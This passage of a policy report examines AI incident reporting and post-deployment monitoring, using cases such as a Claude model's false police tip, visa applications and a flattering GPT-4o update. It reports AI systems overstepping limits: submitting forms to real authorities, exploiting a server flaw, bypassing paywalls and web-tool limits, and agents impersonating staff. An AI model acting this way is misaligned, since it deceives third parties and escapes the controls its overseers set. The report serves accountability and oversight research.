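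The seven do not include deadlines or the contents of a report, but Gailmard and colleagues list both among the things a reporting system must specify. Wei and Heim also did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so their comparison is more useful for deciding how to build a reporting system than whether to build one.

### Learning or accountability

Suppose an engineer discovers that she gave a model access to the internet during a test that was meant to be sealed. If the purpose of reporting is to learn, she should describe her mistake in detail, including the confusing settings page that led to it, so that other companies can check theirs. But if the purpose is to hold her employer responsible, the company's lawyers will want to read her account first and may cut the part about the settings page.

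This conflict helps explain why few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. Learning works best when reports are voluntary, reporters are protected and the recipient cannot punish anyone, whereas accountability needs compulsory reports, named companies and a recipient that can impose penalties. Fear of lawsuits can also leave less to report, because firms may keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them.

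Still, there is some evidence that accountability prevents harm. American states have different laws on what a company must do after a data breach, and the legal scholar Aniket Kesari compared them in 2023. According to Wei and Heim's summary of his results, requiring companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having anything to report. If so, the requirement protected people even if nobody learned from the reports. However, complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, and a stolen database is easier to recognise than most AI incidents.

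Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need a separate system for each. For AI, this could mean mandatory reporting of serious events to a regulator, and a voluntary channel for mistakes and near misses run by another body, as NASA runs one for aviation. That body would need to be able to tell the regulator about a hazard without naming the person who reported it. Otherwise the regulator might never learn of a danger the other body knew about.

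Separate reporting systems can also multiply. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. Two channels with clearly different purposes would be manageable, but a channel for every agency with an interest in AI would be too many.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

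CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event, and the police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay unacceptable.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such behaviour into four kinds. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

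### What each threshold would catch

A reporting threshold can depend on the harm an event caused, the harm it could have caused, or what the model did.

A harm threshold is the easiest to apply and produces the fewest reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A regulator that required reports only of major harm would miss more than 99% of the incidents reported in that study. It would also miss the false tip, because the spam filter had stopped it. CSET's definition of an AI incident includes intangible harm but still requires that somebody experienced the harm.

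Anthropic could not have applied a harm threshold using its own records alone. Its transcript could show that the model had sent the form, but not whether a detective had read it, so the company had to ask the police before it could tell whether anyone had been harmed. Developers will often face this problem when a model acts on somebody else's computer, so a harm threshold should come with a duty to contact whoever was affected.

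The tip counts as a near miss if the test is whether it could have caused harm. Without the spam filter, detectives might have spent days on a false lead or upset the victim's family with questions about it. But the company could reasonably have decided not to report it under a narrower rule, such as the one for medical devices, which covers malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Near-miss thresholds are weak because they require people to agree on what might have happened.

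Minor incidents are worth reporting because they can give warning while the consequences are still small. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that an Anthropic model under test also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The single application in May would have looked trivial, but if somebody had noticed it and asked why a test could submit real government forms, Anthropic might have prevented the false tip in July and the 19 applications in August.

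A behaviour threshold makes certain actions by a model reportable, whatever their result. It could cover any test in which a model sends false information to a public authority or changes a real outside system without its owner's permission. The tip would then be reportable, and nobody would have to guess what a detective might have done with it. A threshold based on disobeying instructions would work less well, because Anthropic could argue that Haiku had followed its assignment, which was to invent tasks on web pages and perform them.

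A broad reporting duty would produce too many reports. After its summer break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four break-ins that the company already knew about and no others as serious. A duty to report every sign of unexpected internet access would have sent the government millions of useless files. Developers should have to report only the events that remain after their own review, and to state how they carried out that review.

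Behaviour lists also miss dangers their drafters did not foresee. A harm threshold can catch these, so the two work better together.

Exemptions need as much care as thresholds. Some states excused companies from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Kesari found that companies then did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law could easily create a similar loophole by exempting events in a test environment. That exemption would make sense for a sealed test, but not for one like the Philadelphia test, in which the model could reach real websites.

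A workable combination would require urgent reports of death, serious injury and major damage, and monthly reports of a short list of behaviours, much as NHTSA accepts monthly reports of minor robotaxi crashes. Other near misses could go to the voluntary channel. The Philadelphia tip, a form that ended up in a spam folder, would have been one line in a monthly report, which seems proportionate.

### When the clock starts

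Suppose the law allows 15 days to report an event. If the period runs from the event itself, Anthropic's deadline was 2 August, which may have passed before anyone knew there was something to report. If it runs from the day someone at the company recognised the tip's significance, a report on 7 October would be on time only if that happened on or after 22 September. If it runs from the day the company concludes that the event is reportable, the company controls the deadline, as General Motors did when it classified stalling as a customer convenience issue.

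The fairest time to start a reporting deadline is when the developer discovers the event, but only the developer's own records can establish that date. A law should therefore require developers to record when a person or a program first flagged an event.

A discovery rule also rewards a company for not looking for incidents. One of the four break-ins took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR. Under a discovery rule, Anthropic would not have to explain the seven months before August, and a company that never searched its transcripts would never have to give an explanation.

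The Consumer Product Safety Commission presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found. An AI law could similarly presume that after a set period, such as 30 days, a developer knows whatever a reasonable search of its logs would have revealed. Developers and regulators would argue over what is reasonable, but a company could no longer avoid its duty to report by leaving its logs unread.

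### A first notice, then a full report

Developers often know that something has gone wrong long before they know why. Wei and Heim therefore suggest requiring them to report severe AI incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and details later. Officials can then decide whether they need to act at once, while the company still has time to investigate properly.

Anthropic's disclosures over the summer followed roughly this course, though not because of such a duty. To disclose the break-ins quickly, the company relied on a fast automated search, and it reported three on 30 July. It found a fourth in August and disclosed it on 9 September, after a much wider search found nothing else as serious. If it had waited for complete results, the public would have learned of the first three about six weeks later.

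First notices contain mistakes because they are filed quickly. If a regulator punishes honest mistakes, companies will delay reporting until their lawyers are sure of every word, but if it never requires corrections, the mistakes will stay on file. The law should let a company leave out what it does not yet know, but not something it does know, such as the fact, missing from Cruise's reports, that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

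### Who is in a position to report

Very few people could have reported the false tip. Anthropic had the transcript, so the company, an employee who read it, or an outside evaluator with access to it could have filed a report. The Philadelphia police had the message but no reason to think an AI had written it. No customer was involved, so a public complaints line would have received no report of it.

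In the pharmacy app case, by contrast, the parents and the hospital know about the overdose and the developer does not. No single group can report both kinds of event. Compulsory reports from developers would cover events that only they know about, but an event like the overdose requires a reporting channel for everyone else.

Other industries use several channels for the same reason. In an emergency department study cited in the fuller version of Wei and Heim's paper, health workers identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports in the FAA's database of wildlife collisions and added information to another 7%. Pesticide reporting has the widest coverage, with contributions from farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies, because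 pesticides can harm anyone from the person spraying a field to the person eating the crop.

Compulsory reports usually outnumber voluntary ones. By one estimate, device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch system. Voluntary reports can still matter, because manufacturers can't report incidents they haven't heard about.

However, few members of the public will report an event on a government website. In one survey, 81% of consumers who reported faulty products went to the seller and 10% to the authorities. A voluntary scheme that relies on the public to contact the regulator will miss most of what the public knows. A better scheme would put a reporting button in the product and require the seller to pass on serious complaints. The mother in the pharmacy example would complain to the pharmacy, the pharmacy would have to tell the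 developer, and the developer would have to tell the regulator if the event met the threshold. The complaint could get lost at any step, as the hospitals' complaints about medical devices did in the 1980s, so the pharmacy should also be able to report directly to the regulator.

Many developers are not ready for incident reporting. Wei and Heim found that some had no channel through which users or the public could report harm, and that existing forms did not always record what the harm was. A company can learn from a thumbs-down button that somebody disliked an answer, but not about harm as serious as a child being hospitalized.

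### Protecting the reporter

In open reporting, anyone may learn who filed the report; in confidential reporting, only the recipient knows; and in anonymous reporting, not even the recipient knows. Compulsory systems mostly use open or confidential reports when the reporter is a company. This makes sense because the regulator has to know whose product failed. Employees, and contractors who depend on the developer for work, need at least confidentiality. Anonymity suits outsiders who can supply the evidence with the report, because nobody can contact them afterwards to ask for it.

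Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Physicians may not act as they say they would, but people in many industries give fear of liability as one reason for not reporting incidents. Much of this fear comes from not knowing the rules. A law can establish in advance whether a court may obtain a report, what liability follows from filing one, and whether developers who share safety information with one another risk breaking competition law.

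The affected organisations may also want protection. Anthropic did not name the websites in its October report, partly because their owners had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to withhold the names from the public, but not from a regulator, who may need to know that four of the sites run the same faulty software. So a report needs a confidential version and a public one. Philadelphia's police chose to speak publicly, which is how people know which website was involved.

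### Who should receive the reports

A regulator can demand more information, order a fix and fine a company that lied. In the nine industries, regulators usually receive the compulsory reports. But a regulator may have a reason not to invite reports if many reports about a product would suggest that the regulator has been doing its job badly. A body without regulatory powers has less reason to avoid reports and can win people's trust more easily, but it can only make recommendations.

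In October 2026, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the declaration, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as the task force's first "action". According to Aydogan's summary, the task force called the requirement a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

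In an emergency, a White House office can reach a chief executive by phone within the hour. It is less suited to collecting routine reports for years, because a later administration could drop the demand as easily as this one made it. The term "security incident" is also ambiguous. It may not cover the cases in which models applied for visas and wrote to the Philadelphia police, because the models used public forms as the public does, and the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

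Developers also have to tell the affected organisation about the event, which they can easily forget when they concentrate on the regulator. The police needed to know that the tip was false more urgently than any AI agency did. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. A law should require developers to notify the affected organisation in every case, with a shorter deadline than for the report to the regulator.

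Most events do not need national attention. Other industries tend to send a national body only severe incidents, those that could grow into a crisis, and those with a lesson for the whole industry. Local schemes and company complaint desks, which have lower reporting thresholds, handle the rest.

### What the recipient must do next

The possible responses Wei and Heim list are sharing information with others who need it, informing the public, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. To learn from an incident, somebody also has to investigate it, classify it, choose a remedy and check later that the remedy worked. A law that sets deadlines only for the company does not ensure that any of this happens. Some American railways left the confidential reporting scheme modelled on aviation's because they thought it was ineffective, and people who never hear what became of their reports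 are likely to stop sending them.

The recipient should therefore have duties of its own. Within a few days of a first notice, it could acknowledge the report, decide whether the danger is continuing and make sure the people affected know. After the full report, it would decide whether to close the case, share the lessons, open an audit or order a fix, and would record its reasons. Some months later, it would ask for evidence that the problem had stopped.

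The recipient of the Philadelphia tip could have written to every large developer to ask whether its automated web tests could submit real forms. This would have been the most valuable response, and it would have taken little effort. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, but that does not affect similar tests at other companies.

### Three proposals

CSET's hybrid model, published in March 2024, has three channels: organisations must report certain incidents, individuals and groups may report others, and the public, including journalists and watchdogs, can use a simple form. A central authority would set minimum requirements, and agencies would adapt them to hospitals, banks or transport. CSET bases this on the experience of American healthcare, where states adopted a national list of serious events in different ways, so nobody could add up the results. It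 also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and AI systems to have something like a flight recorder, which would save the model's technical state when an incident occurs. CSET left the hardest part, defining a reportable incident, for later work.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They are divided into eight groups that cover, among other things, the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. Most of the criteria are optional. The framework is meant to make a report from Japan comparable with one from France, while each country decides for itself how to respond. Anthropic could have used it to describe the false tip well, but would not have been obliged to.

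Other researchers want flaws to be reported before they cause harm. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a process for this in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), and Longpre and colleagues made a broader case in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Both papers borrow from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. Longpre and colleagues would add a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending a report to every company whose model might have the same flaw.

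| Proposal | What prompts a report | Who reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's hybrid model | Harm linked to an AI system | Organisations by law, everyone else by choice | Exactly which incidents are compulsory |
| OECD framework | Whatever each country decides | Whoever each country decides | Deadlines, recipients and penalties |
| Flaw disclosure | A weakness in a model, before any harm | Mainly researchers and users | What to do when nobody can fix the flaw |

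The three fit together fairly well, since one supplies the channels, another the vocabulary and the last an earlier warning. Flaw disclosure is the hardest to adapt from software to AI. A security researcher can usually wait for a patch, but developers often cannot completely remove an unsafe tendency from a model. When the waiting period ends, the researcher may have to choose between publishing a method that still works and not warning users. Outside researchers also cannot find every hazard; for example, none of them could have known that Anthropic's test was able to submit real forms.

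Wei and Heim point out that some AI hazards may be visible only to experts, who may need a reporting channel separate from the public's. An expert reporting a flaw might submit 200 prompts and a success rate, while a parent might send one screenshot and a hospital letter. The same office could receive both reports, but it would need a different form and different reviewers for each.

### A minimal report form

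The form that developers fill in needs to collect enough detail for a stranger to understand the event and judge its urgency. The version below has eight fields for the first notice, due within days, and five for the full report, due perhaps a month later. The right-hand column shows what a report on the Philadelphia tip would contain.

| Field | Entry for the false tip |
|---|---|
| **First notice** | |
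| 1. Reporter, role and contact details | Anthropic, the developer |
| 2. Product, model and exact version | Claude Haiku 4.5, with the version's internal identifier |
| 3. Setting, and what the model could reach | Automated task on live web pages, with the ability to submit forms |
| 4. Date of the event | 18 July 2026 |
| 5. Date of discovery, and how | The day a person or program first flagged the transcript, with the log entry attached |
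| 6. What happened, in order | The model opened a police tip page, wrote that it might have information about a murder and submitted the form |
| 7. Actual and possible harm, each marked as known, suspected or unknown | Unknown until the police replied; afterwards, no known harm and a possible false lead |
| 8. Whether it is continuing, and who has been told | Activity stopped; police told on 7 October |
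| **Full report** | |
| 9. Cause, and how certain the developer is | Why the test allowed real submissions, and why the model did not stop |
| 10. Similar events, and how the developer searched | The visa applications and other forms, with the number of transcripts searched |
| 11. Relevant tests before the event | Whether any test checked if the model would submit sensitive forms |
| 12. Correction, and how the developer will check it | Internet access suspended and training changed, with a date for a repeat test |
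| 13. Evidence kept, and what others may see | Transcript, model version and instructions; a public summary without details of the websites' weaknesses |

Companies would probably resist Fields 5 and 10 the most, because the date of discovery can show that they waited to report the incident and the description of their search can show that they barely looked. Field 10 should also include the number of times the model performed the same kind of task, because three false forms in a hundred attempts suggest a very different problem from three in ten million. Field 11 connects the incident to the assessment before release. If the model passed a relevant test, that test needs to be fixed, and if the developer had no such test, other developers may lack one too.

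A member of the public should see a much shorter form that asks for the product's name, the date, what happened, whether anyone was hurt and the reporter's contact details. It should not require the name of the underlying model. The parents in the pharmacy example could not name the model behind the app, but the recipient of their report can get that from the pharmacy.

Each extra form makes a busy person less likely to fill in any of them. A hospital that has already reported an overdose to a medical regulator should be able to tick a box to send a copy to the AI regulator, leaving the developer to complete the fields about the model.

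## How AI systems in use can be monitored, and what incident counts can show

A developer can report only the events it has noticed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and consulted about 200 outside experts for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. They found broad agreement that AI systems should be monitored after release, but best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are only beginning to appear.

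### What a developer can see

Developers have six main sources of information about a system in use. The table shows how each might help with the pharmacy app that misreads pounds as kilograms.

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The question, the dose the app gave and the model version | Whether the child took the medicine |
| Automated classifiers | Conversations that mention an overdose | A wrong dose that looks like an ordinary answer |
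| Summaries of many conversations | That parents often ask the app about doses | Which answers were wrong |
| User complaints | That a child went to hospital | Errors that parents never noticed |
| Repeated tests of the live system | That an update has broken the conversion from pounds | Any fault the test questions do not cover |
| Reports from business customers | Complaints that reached the pharmacy | Problems the pharmacy fixes or ignores without telling anyone |

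Logs are most useful once somebody knows what to look for. For example, Anthropic searched for unexpected internet access after its staff had learned from break-ins what such an event looks like.

A classifier is a program that sorts conversations into categories, such as those that mention suicide. It can process far more conversations than people could read, but when the danger is rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Counting the flags would make the danger seem about eleven times as common as it is. Mengesha and colleagues note OpenAI's warning that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of rare events, such as its figure of 0.15% for weekly users who show signs of suicidal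 planning.

Companies also look for people who misuse their models. Mengesha and colleagues cite data on 793 attackers who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic gave the data to Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The median attacker sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. The data cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, so they cannot show how many it missed.

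Anthropic built a system called Clio to find uses that nobody has thought to search for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that Clio sorts a batch of conversations into groups with similar content, and Claude then labels each group. An analyst could learn that many people ask about children's medicine without reading any one family's conversation. But most conversations go well, so the analyst could easily miss a few wrong doses in a large group that looks harmless.

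Developers can use complaints to write better tests. OpenAI, for example, has a test made up of cases that users had flagged, and a test like this can show whether a known fault has returned. Simple ratings are less reliable, as the GPT-4o update showed.

Sometimes someone other than a customer notices a problem. In late October 2026, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff, according to the AI Incident Database. Epoch published an account but did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. The models' developers might recognise the event in their logs, but outsiders cannot include it in the incident count for any particular model.

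### Where monitoring stops

Anything a company records to detect harm is also information about its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary use. People might stop asking a chatbot about suicide if they thought its developer was reading their conversations, and the developer would then learn less about how the chatbot responds to such questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists privacy among the main obstacles to tracking the use of AI systems, along with poor infrastructure for sharing what companies learn.

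Under some business contracts, the developer does not keep the customer's requests or the system's answers. A filter can still check each request as it passes, but the developer can't search old conversations for a fault it discovers later. If the service encrypts conversations so that the developer can't read them, any filter has to run on the customer's side. In both cases the customer may have the only records. It could run the developer's search itself and return only the totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system.

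The pharmacy could find the wrong doses this way but would struggle to explain them, because it cannot examine the model or see whether the developer's other customers have the same problem.

A downloaded model is harder still to monitor. Developers can put an identifying pattern, or watermark, into the model's weights, or train the model to output its name and version when asked. These markers might help investigators trace a model after an incident, but they do not help detect one. Tse and colleagues add that the markers are harder to sustain in downloaded models than in hosted ones. They suggest examining publicly posted modified versions, and inferring what might be happening with downloaded models from the misuse of similar hosted ones. That inference is weak, because an attacker who downloads a model to avoid being watched may behave quite differently from one who uses a hosted service.

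### Finding a signal in reports

Once reports arrive, someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. Drug regulators often check whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. Suppose an agency has received these reports:

| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 | 400 |
| All other models | *c* = 50 | *d* = 4,950 | 5,000 |

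The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Self-harm accounts for 20 of the 400 reports on Model X (5%) and 50 of the 5,000 reports on all other models (1%), a ratio of 5. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8.

A ratio of 5 is a good reason to investigate Model X, but it does not prove that the model harmed anyone. For example, its maker may market it as a companion, so that more of its users were already lonely or distressed before they used it. An investigator would remove duplicate reports, read the conversations and check whether the model's answers were dangerous.

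Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper linked Model X to a suicide, 60 more users might report self-harm conversations from months earlier. Self-harm would then make up 80 of 460 reports, and the ratio would rise to about 17 without any change in the model. If instead the maker raised Model X's price and 1,600 customers complained, self-harm would make up 20 of 2,000 reports. The ratio would fall to 1, and the signal would disappear.

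The ratio also doesn't account for how much people use each model. Suppose Model X had 200 million conversations and the other models combined had 100 million. The agency would have received one self-harm report for every 10 million conversations with Model X and one for every 2 million with the others. Model X would have the higher ratio but the lower rate of reports. To estimate a rate of harm, the agency needs the number of uses and some idea of how often people report the harm.

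Dividing reports by group can make a signal clearer. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. In later analysis of reports to the national vaccine system, the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that routinely comparing reports by age and sex would have shown this sooner. An AI agency could compare reports about teenagers and adults in the same way.

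### What the public collections contain

Few people outside the companies can see logs or confidential reports, so much of the research relies on public collections. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that reclassifies the AI Incident Database's entries.

| Collection | Latest size | How entries get in | Main weakness |
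|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 | People submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors check it | Depends on what contributors and editors look for |
| OECD monitor | About 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Software collects news, and AI models sort it | Includes duplicates and general news |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative tracker | 1,600 incidents | An AI model classifies entries from the AI Incident Database | Has the database's gaps and adds errors of its own |

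Another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, covers controversies as well as incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used it to study the types of privacy and ethical incidents and what contributed to them. A repository like this is better for studying individual cases closely than for measuring how common incidents are.

A small group of people supplies most of the submissions to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions. The database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 in the following three months, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. This rise of more than a third partly reflects what Atherton, who compiles the roundups, searched for. Atherton had become interested in AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through local news, and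 about one in ten of the new entries concerned Kosovo. Others described older events, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's monitor covers a much wider range of events. Its entries for 10 November 2026 included a rogue OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website, a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. Each counts as one incident or hazard. The monitor also groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to a week later can become a new entry. The OECD says incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news, but neither trend measures how dangerous the systems are.

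Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during 2024. Harm per use could therefore have fallen while the number of incidents rose.

In the MIT tracker, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of reported incidents between 2021 and 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Fraud has probably become easier, but journalists can also easily find and illustrate stories about fake celebrity videos, which may explain part of the increase.

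The classifications themselves are uncertain. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on how severe the harm was came to only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five sets of categories, but only after the team had rewritten the model's instructions using the same ten incidents, so a fair test would need new incidents.

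Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a series of filters. Somebody must detect the harm, connect it to AI and make a record. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, the database would contain one in 64 of the original cases. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is the most likely to be included, while harm from a credit-scoring program that quietly gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes in a poorer country may never appear.

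### Separating more harm from more use

To deal with the missing count of uses, Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts first ask how many harmful events occur in a specific period among a specific group exposed to a specific risk. Analysts would then estimate exposure and harm for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, analysts should give no estimate.

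The results fall into four categories. A risk is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, "mitigating" if harm per use is falling while use is rising, "concentrating" if harm per use is rising while use is falling, and "receding" if neither is rising. If the data are not enough to tell which category applies, the risk is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues also run a simulation that varies each estimate within its likely error to see how often each category results.

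For self-driving cars, they counted 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 from NHTSA's crash reports. They estimated from industry figures that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation classified the risk as mitigating 91% of the time. The method assumes that reporting stays much the same between periods, but in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions, which may account for some of the apparent improvement.

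Their main example is how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among Americans who raised the subject. Public databases helped little. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches, which together suggested between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of them described large groups of users or chatbots.

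The researchers therefore built an estimate from OpenAI's figures. They applied the company's 0.15% to American users of all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave a bad answer in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% for the rest of the year. By this estimate, there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by about two-thirds, while the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%.

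The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations. The trend is more believable, but it relies almost entirely on one company. The calculation multiplies the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rate, so the finding that chatbots became safer comes largely from OpenAI's own tests. That finding could be wrong for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers. In the simulation, the result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

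The method works worst for deliberate attacks. Verizon's data on large financial companies showed 117 breaches in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the drop at large companies mostly to changes in who supplied data. The researchers left the risk unclassified because no source recorded which attackers had used AI and failed attacks often go unreported.

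There is demand for better figures. In a survey of 44 AI risk professionals, 42 said they would use such results if they could trust them. The simplest improvement would be for other developers to publish the kind of figures OpenAI has published, using the same definitions every year.

### Do incidents leave a trace of monitoring?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether public records of AI failures contain evidence of the monitoring and reporting that official rules call for. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release. After they removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, 480 incidents remained.

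A program then searched the text and other details of each record for evidence related to the EU's AI Act and data protection law (GDPR), and to NIST's voluntary risk management framework. For example, it counted words about a recall or shutdown as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. For each rule that applied, it classified the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

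| Evidence sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | None in 77.1% of incidents |
| Report of a serious incident (AI Act, Article 73) | None in 82.9% of the incidents to which the rule applied |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Present in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal (NIST) | Present in 57.5% |
| Compliance with GDPR | Unclear in 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the law applied |

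These figures measure what the reports mention. A journalist covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to ask whether the software's maker had the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires for high-risk systems. A confidential report to a regulator would leave no public record. Some of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Mumtaz and colleagues say their coding does not replace a legal judgement, so it can't show how many companies broke the law or how many of these events a regulator would have heard about.

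The result on recalls is more informative, because journalists are likely to mention when a company withdraws a product. In more than half of the incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, typically after the harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is the most promising place to start, though they warn that 24 is a small number and that well-run companies may be better at everything.

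A more basic problem with their coding is that the program assessed compliance with Article 72 partly by how each incident came to light. An incident found by a company's own monitoring counted as evidence that the company was monitoring, so part of the gap is true by definition. The database also leaves out most failures that companies find and fix quietly, so the 5% detected internally doesn't show how often internal monitoring works.

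### Adding up individual experiences

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to collect evidence missing from both logs and news stories. People affected by a particular AI system report their problems with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update.

Suppose 40 parents report a strange dose from the pharmacy app. Each report looks like an isolated mistake, but when the pharmacy compares them, it sees that 36 of the parents had entered a weight in pounds, and it knows what to fix. This pattern would not have appeared in the AI Incident Database, because the database collects separate events involving many different systems, and most of these cases would never have been in the news.

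Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, but social media has sometimes served as a crude substitute. After OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, likes and reposts showed how widespread the problem was, which may have led the company to withdraw the update sooner. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but no comparable public response. The delusions were a harder problem to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that separate personal stories also put less pressure on a company than visible evidence of a pattern.

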